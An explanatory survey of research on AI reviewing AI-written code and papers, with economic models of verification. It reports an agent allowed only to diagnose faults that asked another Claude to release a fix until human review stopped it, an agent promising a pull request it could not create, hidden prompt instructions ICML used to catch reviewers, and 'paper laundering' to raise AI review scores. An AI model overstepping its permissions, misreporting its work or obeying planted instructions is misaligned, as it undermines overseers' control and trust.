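Some projects have turned such wishes into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. About three-quarters of those policies allowed AI help, and a similar share required a human to be involved. Such rules return some of the checking to the person who submits the code, but they may also exclude people. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 projects in which one-time contributors got their work merged 18 per cent less often than the researchers would have expected without AI.

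### Six suggestions for each one used

The number of review comments is weak evidence of whether they help. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) applies a stricter test by measuring whether the finished program is more correct than the first draft, counting both the faults the reviewer fixed and the working code it broke. GitHub's records don't contain that measure, but they show which suggestions developers used.

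Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. They looked at comments in which the reviewer wrote replacement code.

| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Share adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Number adopted (approximate) | 14,600 | 14,500 |
| Suggestions for each one adopted | 6.0 | 1.8 |

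Developers adopted a smaller share of suggestions from AI than from people, but almost exactly the same number, because AI made more of them. If judging a suggestion takes two minutes, a developer spends twelve minutes for each AI suggestion adopted and under four for each one adopted from a colleague. However, the colleague also had to read the code and write the suggestion, which could easily take longer than the eight minutes the developer saved.

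Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 29 per cent were wrong. In another 24 per cent of cases, the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the AI may have found a real problem. But in more than 85 per cent of the conversations that an AI reviewer started, nobody wrote a second comment, so we can't tell whether the developer considered the point or ignored it.

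Almost all of this concerns AI reviewing code from human accounts. Only 928 of the conversations involved an agent reviewing agent-written code, and in 94 per cent of those the agent was reviewing its own code.

When people reviewed AI-written code, their conversations ran 11.8 per cent longer than those about human-written code. The difference is only about a fifth of a comment, because conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments. A few conversations go much worse. In one that took sixteen turns, a reviewer asked an agent to split a change in two, and the agent promised to open a second pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

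Chowdhury and Ferdous found that projects merged 45 per cent of the agent-written pull requests that only bots had reviewed, compared with 68 per cent of those that only people had reviewed. They attribute the gap to noisy comments, because few of the comments on abandoned pull requests contained words that signal a serious problem. The gap is weak evidence that bots review badly, because a project may leave the pull requests it doesn't care about to the bots, and a reviewer that catches bad changes should lower the merge rate.

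### Faults that the reviewer sees and passes

In laboratory tests, researchers know where the faults are, so they can measure how often reviewers miss them, which GitHub's records can't show. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models wrong but plausible fixes for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The models accepted fewer of them when set to work harder. Most rejections identified the actual defect, but many of the reviews that accepted a fix also described its defect. A manager who reads the comments as well as the verdict might therefore catch a fault that the review let through. Claude Opus, the only model tested for this, accepted wrong fixes more often where it fully remembered the real one.

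Monperrus proposes training AI reviewers to abstain when they are unsure and to state confidence that matches how often they are right. This would help when a reviewer detects a problem but tends not to act on it, but not when it fails to detect the problem.

Models did fairly well at spotting their own security flaws in *Broken by Default* (2026). They wrote code with flaws that a mathematical solver proved were real. When each model then reviewed its own flawed code, the models recognised it as unsafe in 70 of 89 cases. That 21 per cent miss rate is much closer to that of the reviewer with separate blind spots in the example of the 1,000 reports than to that of the reviewer with shared ones. However, the researchers had asked the models to look for security flaws and showed them only flawed code, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100 per cent.

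A second review also seems worthwhile. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the findings of two reviews by the same model overlapped by about 52 per cent. If both reviews have the same number of findings, the second adds nearly a third to the list, though some of these will be false alarms.

### After the merge

Some faults show up only once the code is in use. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 4.5 per cent of merged agent-written changes needed a fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the human rate (about 2.8 per cent). The project's records at the time of merging were little help in predicting which changes would need fixing. Reading the code itself works a little better. The paper cites a model that does this and, given two changes, only one of which people later modified, identifies that one 67 per cent of the time.

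The extra fixes are few enough that reviewing everything more carefully might not be worthwhile. Suppose an additional half-hour of human review per change would bring the agents' fix rate down to the human one. For 100 changes, reviewers would spend 50 more hours to avoid 1.7 fixes, or about 29 hours per fix avoided. That would probably be worthwhile for a bank's payment system, but not for a program that books meeting rooms.

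Other evidence is more favorable to the agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and counted how many the projects reverted, or undid entirely. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The revert rates for the other three agents were no different from the rate for people. Perhaps agents make more small mistakes than people without making more serious ones, but the samples also differ.

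People who use AI more also do more work of every kind, including bug fixes, which complicates these comparisons. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labelled change than after merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. After the researchers allowed for this, no clear difference in bug fixes remained, so the extra fixes are not clear evidence of bad code. The 4.5 per cent figure counts only verified fixes, so differences in activity should affect it less.

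All three comparisons are about who wrote the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* does not measure how many of the fixes a review would have prevented, and leaves that to later research.

### What companies say about themselves

Anthropic has published a lot about how it reviews code, but it sells the tools it describes, so its numbers are partly advertising. Jason Clinton, its deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80 per cent of the code the company merges. Anthropic also says that merges to its main codebase grew from about 2,500 to more than 30,000 a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take more than 600 full-time reviewers.

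Several AI reviewers examine each pull request, each looking for one kind of problem. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16 to 54 per cent. Clinton estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, and missed the rest. People still approve every change to the most sensitive code and check a sample of the automatic approvals, but Clinton doesn't say how many mistakes they find in the sample.

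He argues that reviewers with separate, narrow tasks don't share blind spots. This is doubtful if they are all the same model, because a narrower task changes what a model looks for but not its training. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) makes this complaint about the Claude Code team, whose AI reviewers are all Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29. One person's log is weak evidence, and the share of bugs may be inflated because people tend to ask for a second opinion on the changes that worry them.

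The Claude Code team's stated aim is to minimise human review time without increasing reverts or incidents (*How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang, 2026). A classifier reads each change and decides how much human review it needs, if any. According to paddo's summary of the results, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. The total number of reverted changes therefore stayed roughly the same or rose a little. That is a good result, although reverts count only the faults that somebody noticed, and newer models may deserve some of the credit.

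InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. No one had to work late for this, but each round gives a faulty version another chance to pass. Clinton describes an agent that was only permitted to diagnose faults but messaged another Claude to ask it to release the fix. A human review step stopped it.

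Clinton relays figures from the software company Intercom, which approves 19 per cent of its pull requests automatically. Its releases doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 per cent. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, each change that a person submits has about twice as much code as a year earlier. Developers there also submit 51 per cent more changes a month, which makes about three times as much code per developer, and reviewers now get to a smaller share of changes within a day.

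### What tests can't settle

Code suits this arrangement better than almost any other office writing because a computer can run it. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test that give an agent evidence instead of an opinion. For the shop with the double delivery charge, an end-to-end test would place an order as a customer would, change the address and check the bill. A property test would try thousands of random orders and check that each total includes delivery exactly once. A differential test would run the old and new versions on the same orders and flag any bill that changed when it shouldn't have.

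Projects can also undo a bad merge quickly, which limits the harm from mistakes as long as somebody notices them soon. But reverting a merge doesn't fix some kinds of damage, such as deleted records or leaked passwords.

But a test checks only what its author thought of. The wrong Django fixes looked right until a strengthened test exposed them. Security is especially hard to test because ordinary tests cover what customers are supposed to do with a program, not what a stranger could make it do. A test also can't show whether the shop should have charged for delivery at all, or whether the fix will make next year's changes harder. In Zhong and colleagues' data, the AI suggestions that developers adopted made the code slightly longer and more complicated on average, while those from people made it slightly simpler. Both effects were tiny, but the added complexity would accumulate if AI made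 most of the suggestions.

Programmers have also long used review to learn what their colleagues are doing. Among human reviewers' comments on human-written code, 31 per cent were questions about what the code was for or why the author had written it that way. AI reviewers hardly ever ask such questions. In Kerner's survey, only 26 per cent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. A team can merge code for months without that understanding, but will need it when the delivery charge is wrong again and the agent can't find out why.

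## AI reviewing AI-written research

A computer can test a program by running it, but it can't check most research papers that way, so science relies on peer review. A journal or conference sends each submission to a few researchers in the same field, who judge whether it is correct, new and important. An editor (at a conference, an area chair) then uses their reports to decide whether to accept it. Much of the evidence on AI in this process comes from machine learning, where the big conferences review full papers, decide on thousands at a time and sometimes make the reviews public.

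### More papers, and reviews that AI wrote

ICML, one of the largest of these conferences, received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers for its main programme wrote about five reviews each. Submissions to AAAI, which covers all of AI, roughly doubled in a year to nearly 29,000, and the organisers tripled their review committee to 28,000 people. Almost all reviewing is unpaid, and Verma notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) that much of it falls on doctoral students and other early-career researchers.

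Journal submissions are growing too. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites company reports that submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and that submissions to Springer Nature grew by more than 30 per cent. By comparison, the number of published papers grew by 4 to 6 per cent a year over much of the twentieth century. AI isn't the only possible cause, but submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42 per cent after ChatGPT came out, and its editors attributed nearly all of the increase to manuscripts largely written by AI (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*).

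Reviewers use AI too. At ICLR, another large machine learning conference, a detector classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for 2026, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-written. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) use these labels in their case against automated reviewing, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. Such detectors often mistake a person's review for an AI's if AI has polished the wording, so some of the 21 per cent may contain opinions that a person formed. Even so, a paper that AI helped to write now has a good chance of being reviewed by someone who used AI to judge it.

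### Whether AI reviewers favour AI papers

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text AI had written, and called a text AI-assisted if the share was above 15 per cent. These are the average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10.

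| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviewers gave everybody higher scores, but they gave AI-assisted papers a bonus two and a half times as large. That looks like self-preference.

However, the AI-assisted papers were also weaker, and AI-assisted reviewers are lenient toward weak papers in general. Sharma and colleagues grouped papers by one human reviewer's score, then compared the other reviews. When that score was 3 or less, the AI-assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the human ones. For better papers, the gap was close to zero.

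They then compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper for the 10,945 papers that had both. The bonus was now 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 for the others, a difference that chance could explain. Leniency towards weak papers could also produce a gap of that size on its own. About half of the AI-assisted papers were in the weakest group, compared with just over a quarter of the others. If reviewers add 0.45 points to papers in that group and nothing to the rest, AI-assisted papers gain 0.23 on average and the others 0.12.

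AI-assisted reviewers may still have a small real preference for AI-assisted papers. In one analysis, they remained more lenient toward AI-assisted papers of middling quality, and the top group contained only 29 AI-assisted papers. The cause may not matter much to an author competing for limited places, because if weak papers get extra points and AI-assisted papers are more often weak, AI-assisted papers gain an advantage even without such a preference.

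All of these reviewers were people who had used AI to some degree. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write reviews by itself, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever human reviewers had thought of it, so an editor can't use its scores to tell papers apart.

Almost half of area chairs' summary reports at ICLR 2025 also showed signs of AI use, and papers with such reports had about 24 per cent higher odds of acceptance than others with the same scores. GPT-4o by itself accepted 19 per cent of a sample of papers, while the area chairs had accepted 47 per cent, so the chairs evidently weren't just copying its verdicts.

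#### A simulation with the opposite result

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found that AI reviewers score AI-written papers higher. They took 100 real ICLR submissions and had AI write a paper from each one's keywords. In the revised version of the study, three 2026 models then reviewed all 200 papers without human help. The AI-written papers scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average. Under GPT-5.5, 56 per cent of the AI-written papers passed the bar for acceptance, compared with 47 per cent of the human ones. Under the other two models the figures were 71 per cent and just under half.

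Li and colleagues also asked people with graduate training in computer science to compare human and AI papers without knowing who had written them. Two people judged each of only 15 pairs. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7 per cent) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3 per cent), with three ties. AI reviewers had favoured the AI paper most strongly in these pairs, so one would expect people to disagree with them there. The judges' preference for human papers may well be weaker across all 100 pairs.

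| | Sharma and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Real submissions, some with AI-assisted text | Real submissions, and papers AI wrote on the same topics |
| Reviewers | People, some of them using AI | AI alone |
| Comparison | AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper | AI reviews of two different papers |
| Extra points for AI papers | About 0.1, possibly chance | 0.14 to 0.33 |

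Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI help makes reviewers more lenient toward AI papers than other reviewers of the same papers. Li and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer ranks an AI paper above a human one. A preference for the AI papers in their study probably didn't reflect better quality, because the AI had only predicted the results of its experiments and never ran them. Li and colleagues capped the invented improvements at the size of those in the matching human paper, so that the AI papers couldn't win by claiming larger ones.

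Their best evidence that style matters comes from human papers. When AI reworded 40 per cent of a paper's text and left the results alone, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase about equal to the AI papers' advantage. The AI reviewers also scored papers that expose a weakness, such as an audit for bias or a study of how models fail, 0.31 to 0.48 points below new-method papers that human reviewers had rated equally. Such a bias would discourage research that finds faults in AI systems.

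Both results can be right, because the model's preferences have little effect on a review when the reviewer forms her own opinion and has AI write it up, but carry over fully when she submits whatever the model produces.

### A ban that many reviewers broke

The organisers of ICML 2026 ran a randomized trial of two rules on reviewers' use of AI. One banned it entirely, and the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their own wording, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers randomly moved a tenth to reviewers under the ban.

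| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The only clear differences were that reviews were 7 per cent longer where the conference allowed AI and area chairs rated them very slightly better. About half of this rating advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. They also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one rule or the other and compared reviews of the same paper. Here too, reviewers who could use AI wrote a little more, but neither their scores nor the quality ratings differed.

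Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban said they had used AI, as did 91.5 per cent of those allowed to use it. Of the reviewers with limited permission, 36.5 per cent admitted using it in at least one way the rules forbade, often citing their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. The survey excluded reviewers the conference had already caught breaking the rules.

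To catch reviewers who broke its ban on using AI, ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent them. If a reviewer uploaded a paper to an AI model, the instructions told the model to include two particular phrases in its answer. The check flagged about 1.5 per cent of reviews under the ban, and the conference rejected 497 submissions by 398 of the reviewers it caught. The check could only catch people who pasted in the AI's text without noticing the odd phrases, which helps explain why far more people admitted using AI than were caught.

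Many reviewers broke the ban, so what the trial can rule out depends on how many changed their AI use because of the rules. The margin of error for scores was about 0.07 points either way. If the survey is right, the rules changed AI use for roughly 69 in 100 reviewers, and the effect on those reviewers' scores is unlikely to be more than about 0.1 points. But a detector classed 48 per cent of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 per cent under the looser rule. If that difference means the rules changed AI use for only 13 in 100 reviewers, those reviewers' scores could have moved by half a point without the effect being detectable in the trial.

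The trial also can't show whether AI judges papers well, because neither rule allowed reviewers to let AI do the judging. Kim and colleagues say the trial measures the effect of assigning a rule. A conference choosing between these two rules can expect much the same decisions under both.

### Official AI reviews at AAAI

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review on top of at least two human ones. The system examined the argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps, could run code and search the web, and then criticised its own draft. It took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered. The AI reviews contained no scores and didn't replace any human reviewers.

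Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about human or AI reviews. They rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (by 0.61). On the other three, they thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Only 14 per cent of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

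These ratings are encouraging, but authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, one for every 40 papers, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. Everyone also knew which review came from AI.

AI did even better in a blind comparison. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid human experts had written and that editors and authors had thought unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. The judges were an AI model and former journal editors, and Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that both usually chose the AI review.

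In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) doubts both the AI judge and the human editors. The AI judge was ChatGPT, which may share the tastes of the AI reviewer, Claude Opus. The editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would, so they could see whether a review was clear and specific but would struggle to tell whether its main complaint was right. King and Worthington themselves cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know the source of each review rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

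Li worries most about the work AI reviews create for authors, who normally have to answer every point a reviewer raises. He has seen AI produce more than 30 points on one paper. If each takes an author twenty minutes to answer, a review that cost a dollar creates more than ten hours of work. AAAI didn't require authors to answer the AI review point by point, so its survey didn't measure how they would feel about having to. Li found no study of AI reviews in an ordinary review process where authors must reply.

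#### Correct, but important?

The most common complaint about the AAAI reviews was that they judged novelty and importance badly. Biswas and colleagues' own test suggests the same weakness. They had AI plant 783 flaws in published papers, and the system found 64 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent for a model given a single simple prompt. It found 76 per cent of the flaws in correctness but only 45 per cent of those in significance.

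Lu and colleagues found a similar split with real editorial decisions. They asked GPT-4o to referee finance papers from 2024 conferences, then tracked which ones the three leading finance journals published within two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44 per cent more likely to be published there. The model's marks for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but its marks for originality and significance did not. The newer GPT-5 showed the same pattern, as did GPT-4o on 41 accounting papers.

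Only about 18 of the 276 finance papers reached those journals, so the study could have missed a modest ability to spot originality. But the pattern fits the complaints at AAAI, and it matters because most submissions are correct and the decision often depends on importance, according to a guide for referees that Lu and colleagues cite. When they had the model read that guide first, its marks for originality and significance still predicted nothing.

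### Similar opinions and easy tricks

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI should not write reviews. They set two minimum conditions: AI reviewers must not reduce the variety of opinions, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. In their tests, current models failed both.

They measured variety by how similar the reviews were in meaning and wording. Among the real ICLR reviews, those written by AI were only slightly more alike across different papers than the rest (0.486 against 0.467, where 1 means identical). The difference was larger when they generated their own AI reviews of 60 papers. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two human ones. The models also reused stock questions, and one used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22 per cent of papers.

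Similar wording doesn't prove similar opinions, but AI reviewers' scores also correlated more with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). A second AI review of a paper therefore adds less than a second human review.

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's decisions. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly favours the human reviewers, because papers had about four reviews each and AI wrote only a fifth of all reviews, so the human average was usually based on more reviews.

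To test whether AI reviewers can be tricked, researchers gave a model a paper together with its AI review and asked for a rewrite, a practice they call "paper laundering". Across 24 combinations of instructions and models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. Rewriting also made the papers more alike. Paper laundering breaks no conference's rules, unlike hiding instructions to the reviewer in a paper.

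Clearer writing could justify some of the gain in score. But the rewrites mostly added hedges such as "may" and emphasis such as "robust", and many of the more substantial changes were interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Unsupported interpretations don't seem to merit a higher score.

Human reviewing is poor too. In an experiment at NeurIPS, roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. But Baumann and colleagues argue that people's mistakes partly cancel out when several review a paper, while AI reviewers share many of theirs. A trick that works on one human reviewer may also fail on the next, whereas a rewrite that gets a better review from a widely used model will work every time that model is used. This is a strong argument against replacing all the reviewers of a paper with AI, but a much weaker one against adding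 one AI review to three human ones, as long as the area chair treats it as a single opinion.

One proposal is to test AI reviewers on real submissions before using them. Two conferences ran experiments of this kind in 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help, or with a structured AI tool, and area chairs rated the reviews without knowing which was which. EMNLP, a language-technology conference, showed authors AI reviews only after they had replied to the human ones, so the AI played no part in decisions.

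Authors' longer-term reactions are harder to study. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and official documents for *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They found good evidence that AI is increasing the number of papers and that authors can manipulate AI reviewers, but much less evidence about how people adapt once conferences introduce new rules.

### How cheaper papers can leave less verified knowledge

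Achim, an economist at the University of York, shows that making papers easier to write could damage peer review even if nobody cheats and the number of authors stays the same. In his model, authors know how good their research is, but the editor sees only how ambitious a paper is and uses that to decide how closely reviewers should examine it. Reviewers are volunteers who give more time when they expect each hour to produce more of what Achim calls verified knowledge. Ambition signals quality, much as a tailored cover letter once did, as long as authors with weak research find an ambitious paper too much work.

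In a simplified example, a field has ten strong authors and ten weak ones. Reviewing a paper properly takes ten hours, and establishes knowledge worth 10 points if the author is strong and 2 if the author is weak. The reviewers have 100 hours in total, enough for ten papers. At first only the strong authors write ambitious papers, so the editor sends those ten to the reviewers. Then AI lets the weak authors write papers that look just as ambitious, and the editor has to choose ten of the twenty at random.

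| | Before AI | With AI, same reviewer time | With AI, after reviewers cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Strong papers reviewed | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Weak papers reviewed | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Verified knowledge | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| Knowledge per hour | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An hour of reviewing now establishes 0.6 points of verified knowledge instead of 1. If reviewers cut their time in proportion, they spend 60 hours, and verified knowledge falls to 36. This happens even though nobody has done worse research, because reviewers spend half their time on the wrong papers and are then less willing to review.

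The editor in Achim's model can do better than choose at random. She can demand even more ambitious papers, but reviewers then have more to check. She can also have strong papers checked less closely and weak ones more closely, so that weak authors gain less by imitating strong ones, but this uses reviewers' time on the papers where checking establishes the least. Achim proves that once papers are easy enough to produce, making them even easier does not increase verified knowledge and may reduce it, even under the best policy. The decline can stop if the editor ends up treating all authors alike. If she could see quality directly, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge.

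This is a theoretical result, and Achim doesn't estimate how far along this path any field is. Authors also save time when papers are easier to produce, so society could be better off even with less verified knowledge. There is some evidence that reviewers are withdrawing. In one large submission system, they accepted 43 per cent of invitations in 2018 and 22 per cent in 2024. But most of those years came before ChatGPT, and ecology journals had seen a similar decline between 2003 and 2015. Conferences like ICML require many of their authors to review, so people who lose interest can't easily refuse, and they may take less care or hand the job to an AI instead.

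#### Achim's remedies

One remedy is a submission fee that rises with a paper's ambition. In the example, if authors value a review at what it establishes, a fee worth 5 points on ambitious papers would deter weak authors, who gain 2 from a review, but not strong ones, who gain 10. A flat fee works less well because, although it may deter some people from submitting at all, those who do submit pay the same for either kind of paper and so have no reason to choose a modest one. In a census of 500 economics journals that Achim cites, 23 per cent charged a submission fee, with a median of $143. Such fees are typically flat. Any fee is also harder on researchers with little funding.

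Journals could instead sell reviewers' time. Authors with weak papers would then pay for the hours they use, and in the model, making papers easier to produce would no longer do harm overall. But Achim says that paying reviewers by the hour or by the report doesn't reward care or thoroughness.

Editors could also look for better evidence of quality before they send a paper out for review, such as information about its research methods. This evidence has to be hard to fake. A score from an AI reviewer would be a poor choice because a 25-cent rewrite can raise it.

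Better checking tools are the most promising remedy, because AI already does part of the checking well. Achim's pessimistic result depends on the assumption that AI makes papers easier to write but not easier to review. If software checks the calculations, code and proofs, reviewers can spend less time on each paper and concentrate on whether the work is new and important. Lu and colleagues recommend the same division of labour. It saves time only if reviewers stop making those checks themselves. AAAI didn't test this, because it added its AI review to the usual human ones.

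## What becomes scarce, and who is paid, when AI both does and checks the work

In Achim's model of scientific publishing, easier writing can do harm because reviewers' hours are limited. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu make a similar argument about the whole economy. They expect that once machines can do most tasks, people who can tell whether the machines did them properly will be scarce, and pay will move towards those people and whoever takes responsibility for the result.

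### A cost that falls and a cost that doesn't

Every task in the model has two costs. The cost of having AI do it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person check it is

**expert's wage × time until the result shows whether the work was right ÷ expert's experience**

A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good investment. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because whoever approved the decision is responsible for it the whole time. Experience shortens the wait, since an expert can often foresee how something will turn out, but experts charge more. If someone with four times the experience checks four times as fast and charges eight times as much an hour, her check costs twice as much.

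A company uses AI for a task if that costs less than a person's wage, and has a person check the result if it can afford the check. These two conditions give four kinds of task, which the paper names.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

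More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but tasks move from right to left only if checking also gets cheaper. The paper calls the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone the "verifiable share". It defines the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The gap can mislead, because a task that only people can do and anyone can check makes it smaller without reducing the danger, which comes from tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone.

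### Ten times as many reports

Suppose a consultancy's junior staff write 100 reports a month, spending ten hours on each, and its senior staff spend two hours checking each one. Then AI starts writing 1,000 reports a month, and one in ten is wrong. The senior staff find a little more time for checking.

| Per month | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports produced | 100 | 1,000 |
| Senior hours for checking | 200 | 220 |
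| Reports checked | 100 | 110 |
| Share checked | 100% | 11% |
| Wrong reports among the unchecked | 0 | 89 |

Measured output has risen tenfold, but checked output has risen by a tenth. The junior staff now have 1,000 free hours, and if they could check as well as their seniors, the company could check 610 reports instead of 110. In the model they can't, because checking depends on experience. That is probably partly true of a real consultancy, where a junior can confirm that the figures add up but may not notice that the advice is bad.

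In the model, the 89 wrong reports drain resources from the rest of the economy, because they pass for good work until somebody acts on them. The model also assumes that the other 801 unchecked reports, which are right, add nothing to output. That assumption is too harsh, since a client benefits from a sound report whether or not anyone checked it. Suppose a sound report earns $1,000, and a wrong one earns nothing and does $12,000 of damage. The unchecked reports then earn $801,000 and do $1,068,000 of damage, a net loss of $267,000. If a wrong report did only $4,000 of damage, they would produce a net gain of $445,000. At this error rate, unchecked work is worth having until the damage from a wrong report reaches nine times the earnings from a sound one.

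#### The hollow and the augmented economy

Catalini and colleagues describe two directions the economy could take. In the "hollow" economy, companies keep adding AI output that nobody has checked. Recorded activity grows much faster than useful output, and hidden errors build up until something breaks. Their examples include the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped drain the American stock market of buyers within minutes, and the home-buying business of the property website Zillow, whose pricing software overvalued houses. In the "augmented" economy, companies expand their use of AI only as fast as they can check it. They pay for tools that make its behaviour easier to inspect, and for training that gives people the experience to judge it.

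The flash crash and Zillow's losses happened before generative AI was in wide use. They show that automated systems can fail expensively, but they aren't evidence that the whole economy is becoming hollow. The paper doesn't estimate how much of today's AI output anyone checks.

It predicts, more boldly, that wages for any task whose result a machine can measure will fall towards the cost of the computing, however many years of education the task used to require. It also predicts that pay will rise for people who can check difficult work, and that profits will go to companies with reliable evidence, such as records of past mistakes and outcomes, and to companies that can afford to guarantee a result. Some people will also pay extra for things that a human made. According to Murray, Catalini calls selling guarantees "liability as a service", in contrast to software as a service.

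The checkers' advantage may not last. Whenever an expert corrects an AI's work, she creates data that can train the next AI to replace her. She could refuse the paid work, but another expert would probably take it. The paper calls this the "codifier's curse".

Catalini has spent much of his career in cryptocurrency, and the paper recommends cryptographic records of who or what produced a piece of work. Such a record could prove which model wrote the consultancy's report and who approved it, but not that the report is correct.

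### When the slowest step limits everything

Other economists reach a similar conclusion about scarcity without assuming that unchecked work does damage. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of essential tasks in which plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links. In a simple version with two tasks, writing and checking,

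**output = 1 ÷ (1/writing + 1/checking)**

The table applies this formula. It assumes a competitive market, where the people and machines doing each task earn the value added by the last unit of their work.

| | Before AI | AI writes ten times as much | AI also checks ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Checking | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Output | 5 | 9.1 | 50 |
| Paid for writing | 2.5 | 0.8 | 25 |
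| Paid for checking | 2.5 | 8.3 | 25 |

Ten times as much writing raises output by about 80 per cent, and even an unlimited amount could only double it. Pay for checking more than triples, while pay for writing falls by two-thirds. This supports Catalini's claim about who gets paid, at least as long as people do the checking.

Jones and Tonetti use the full version of the model to explain American growth since 1950. Most of the gain from automation came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in private business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060,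 when machines take over the last weak links.

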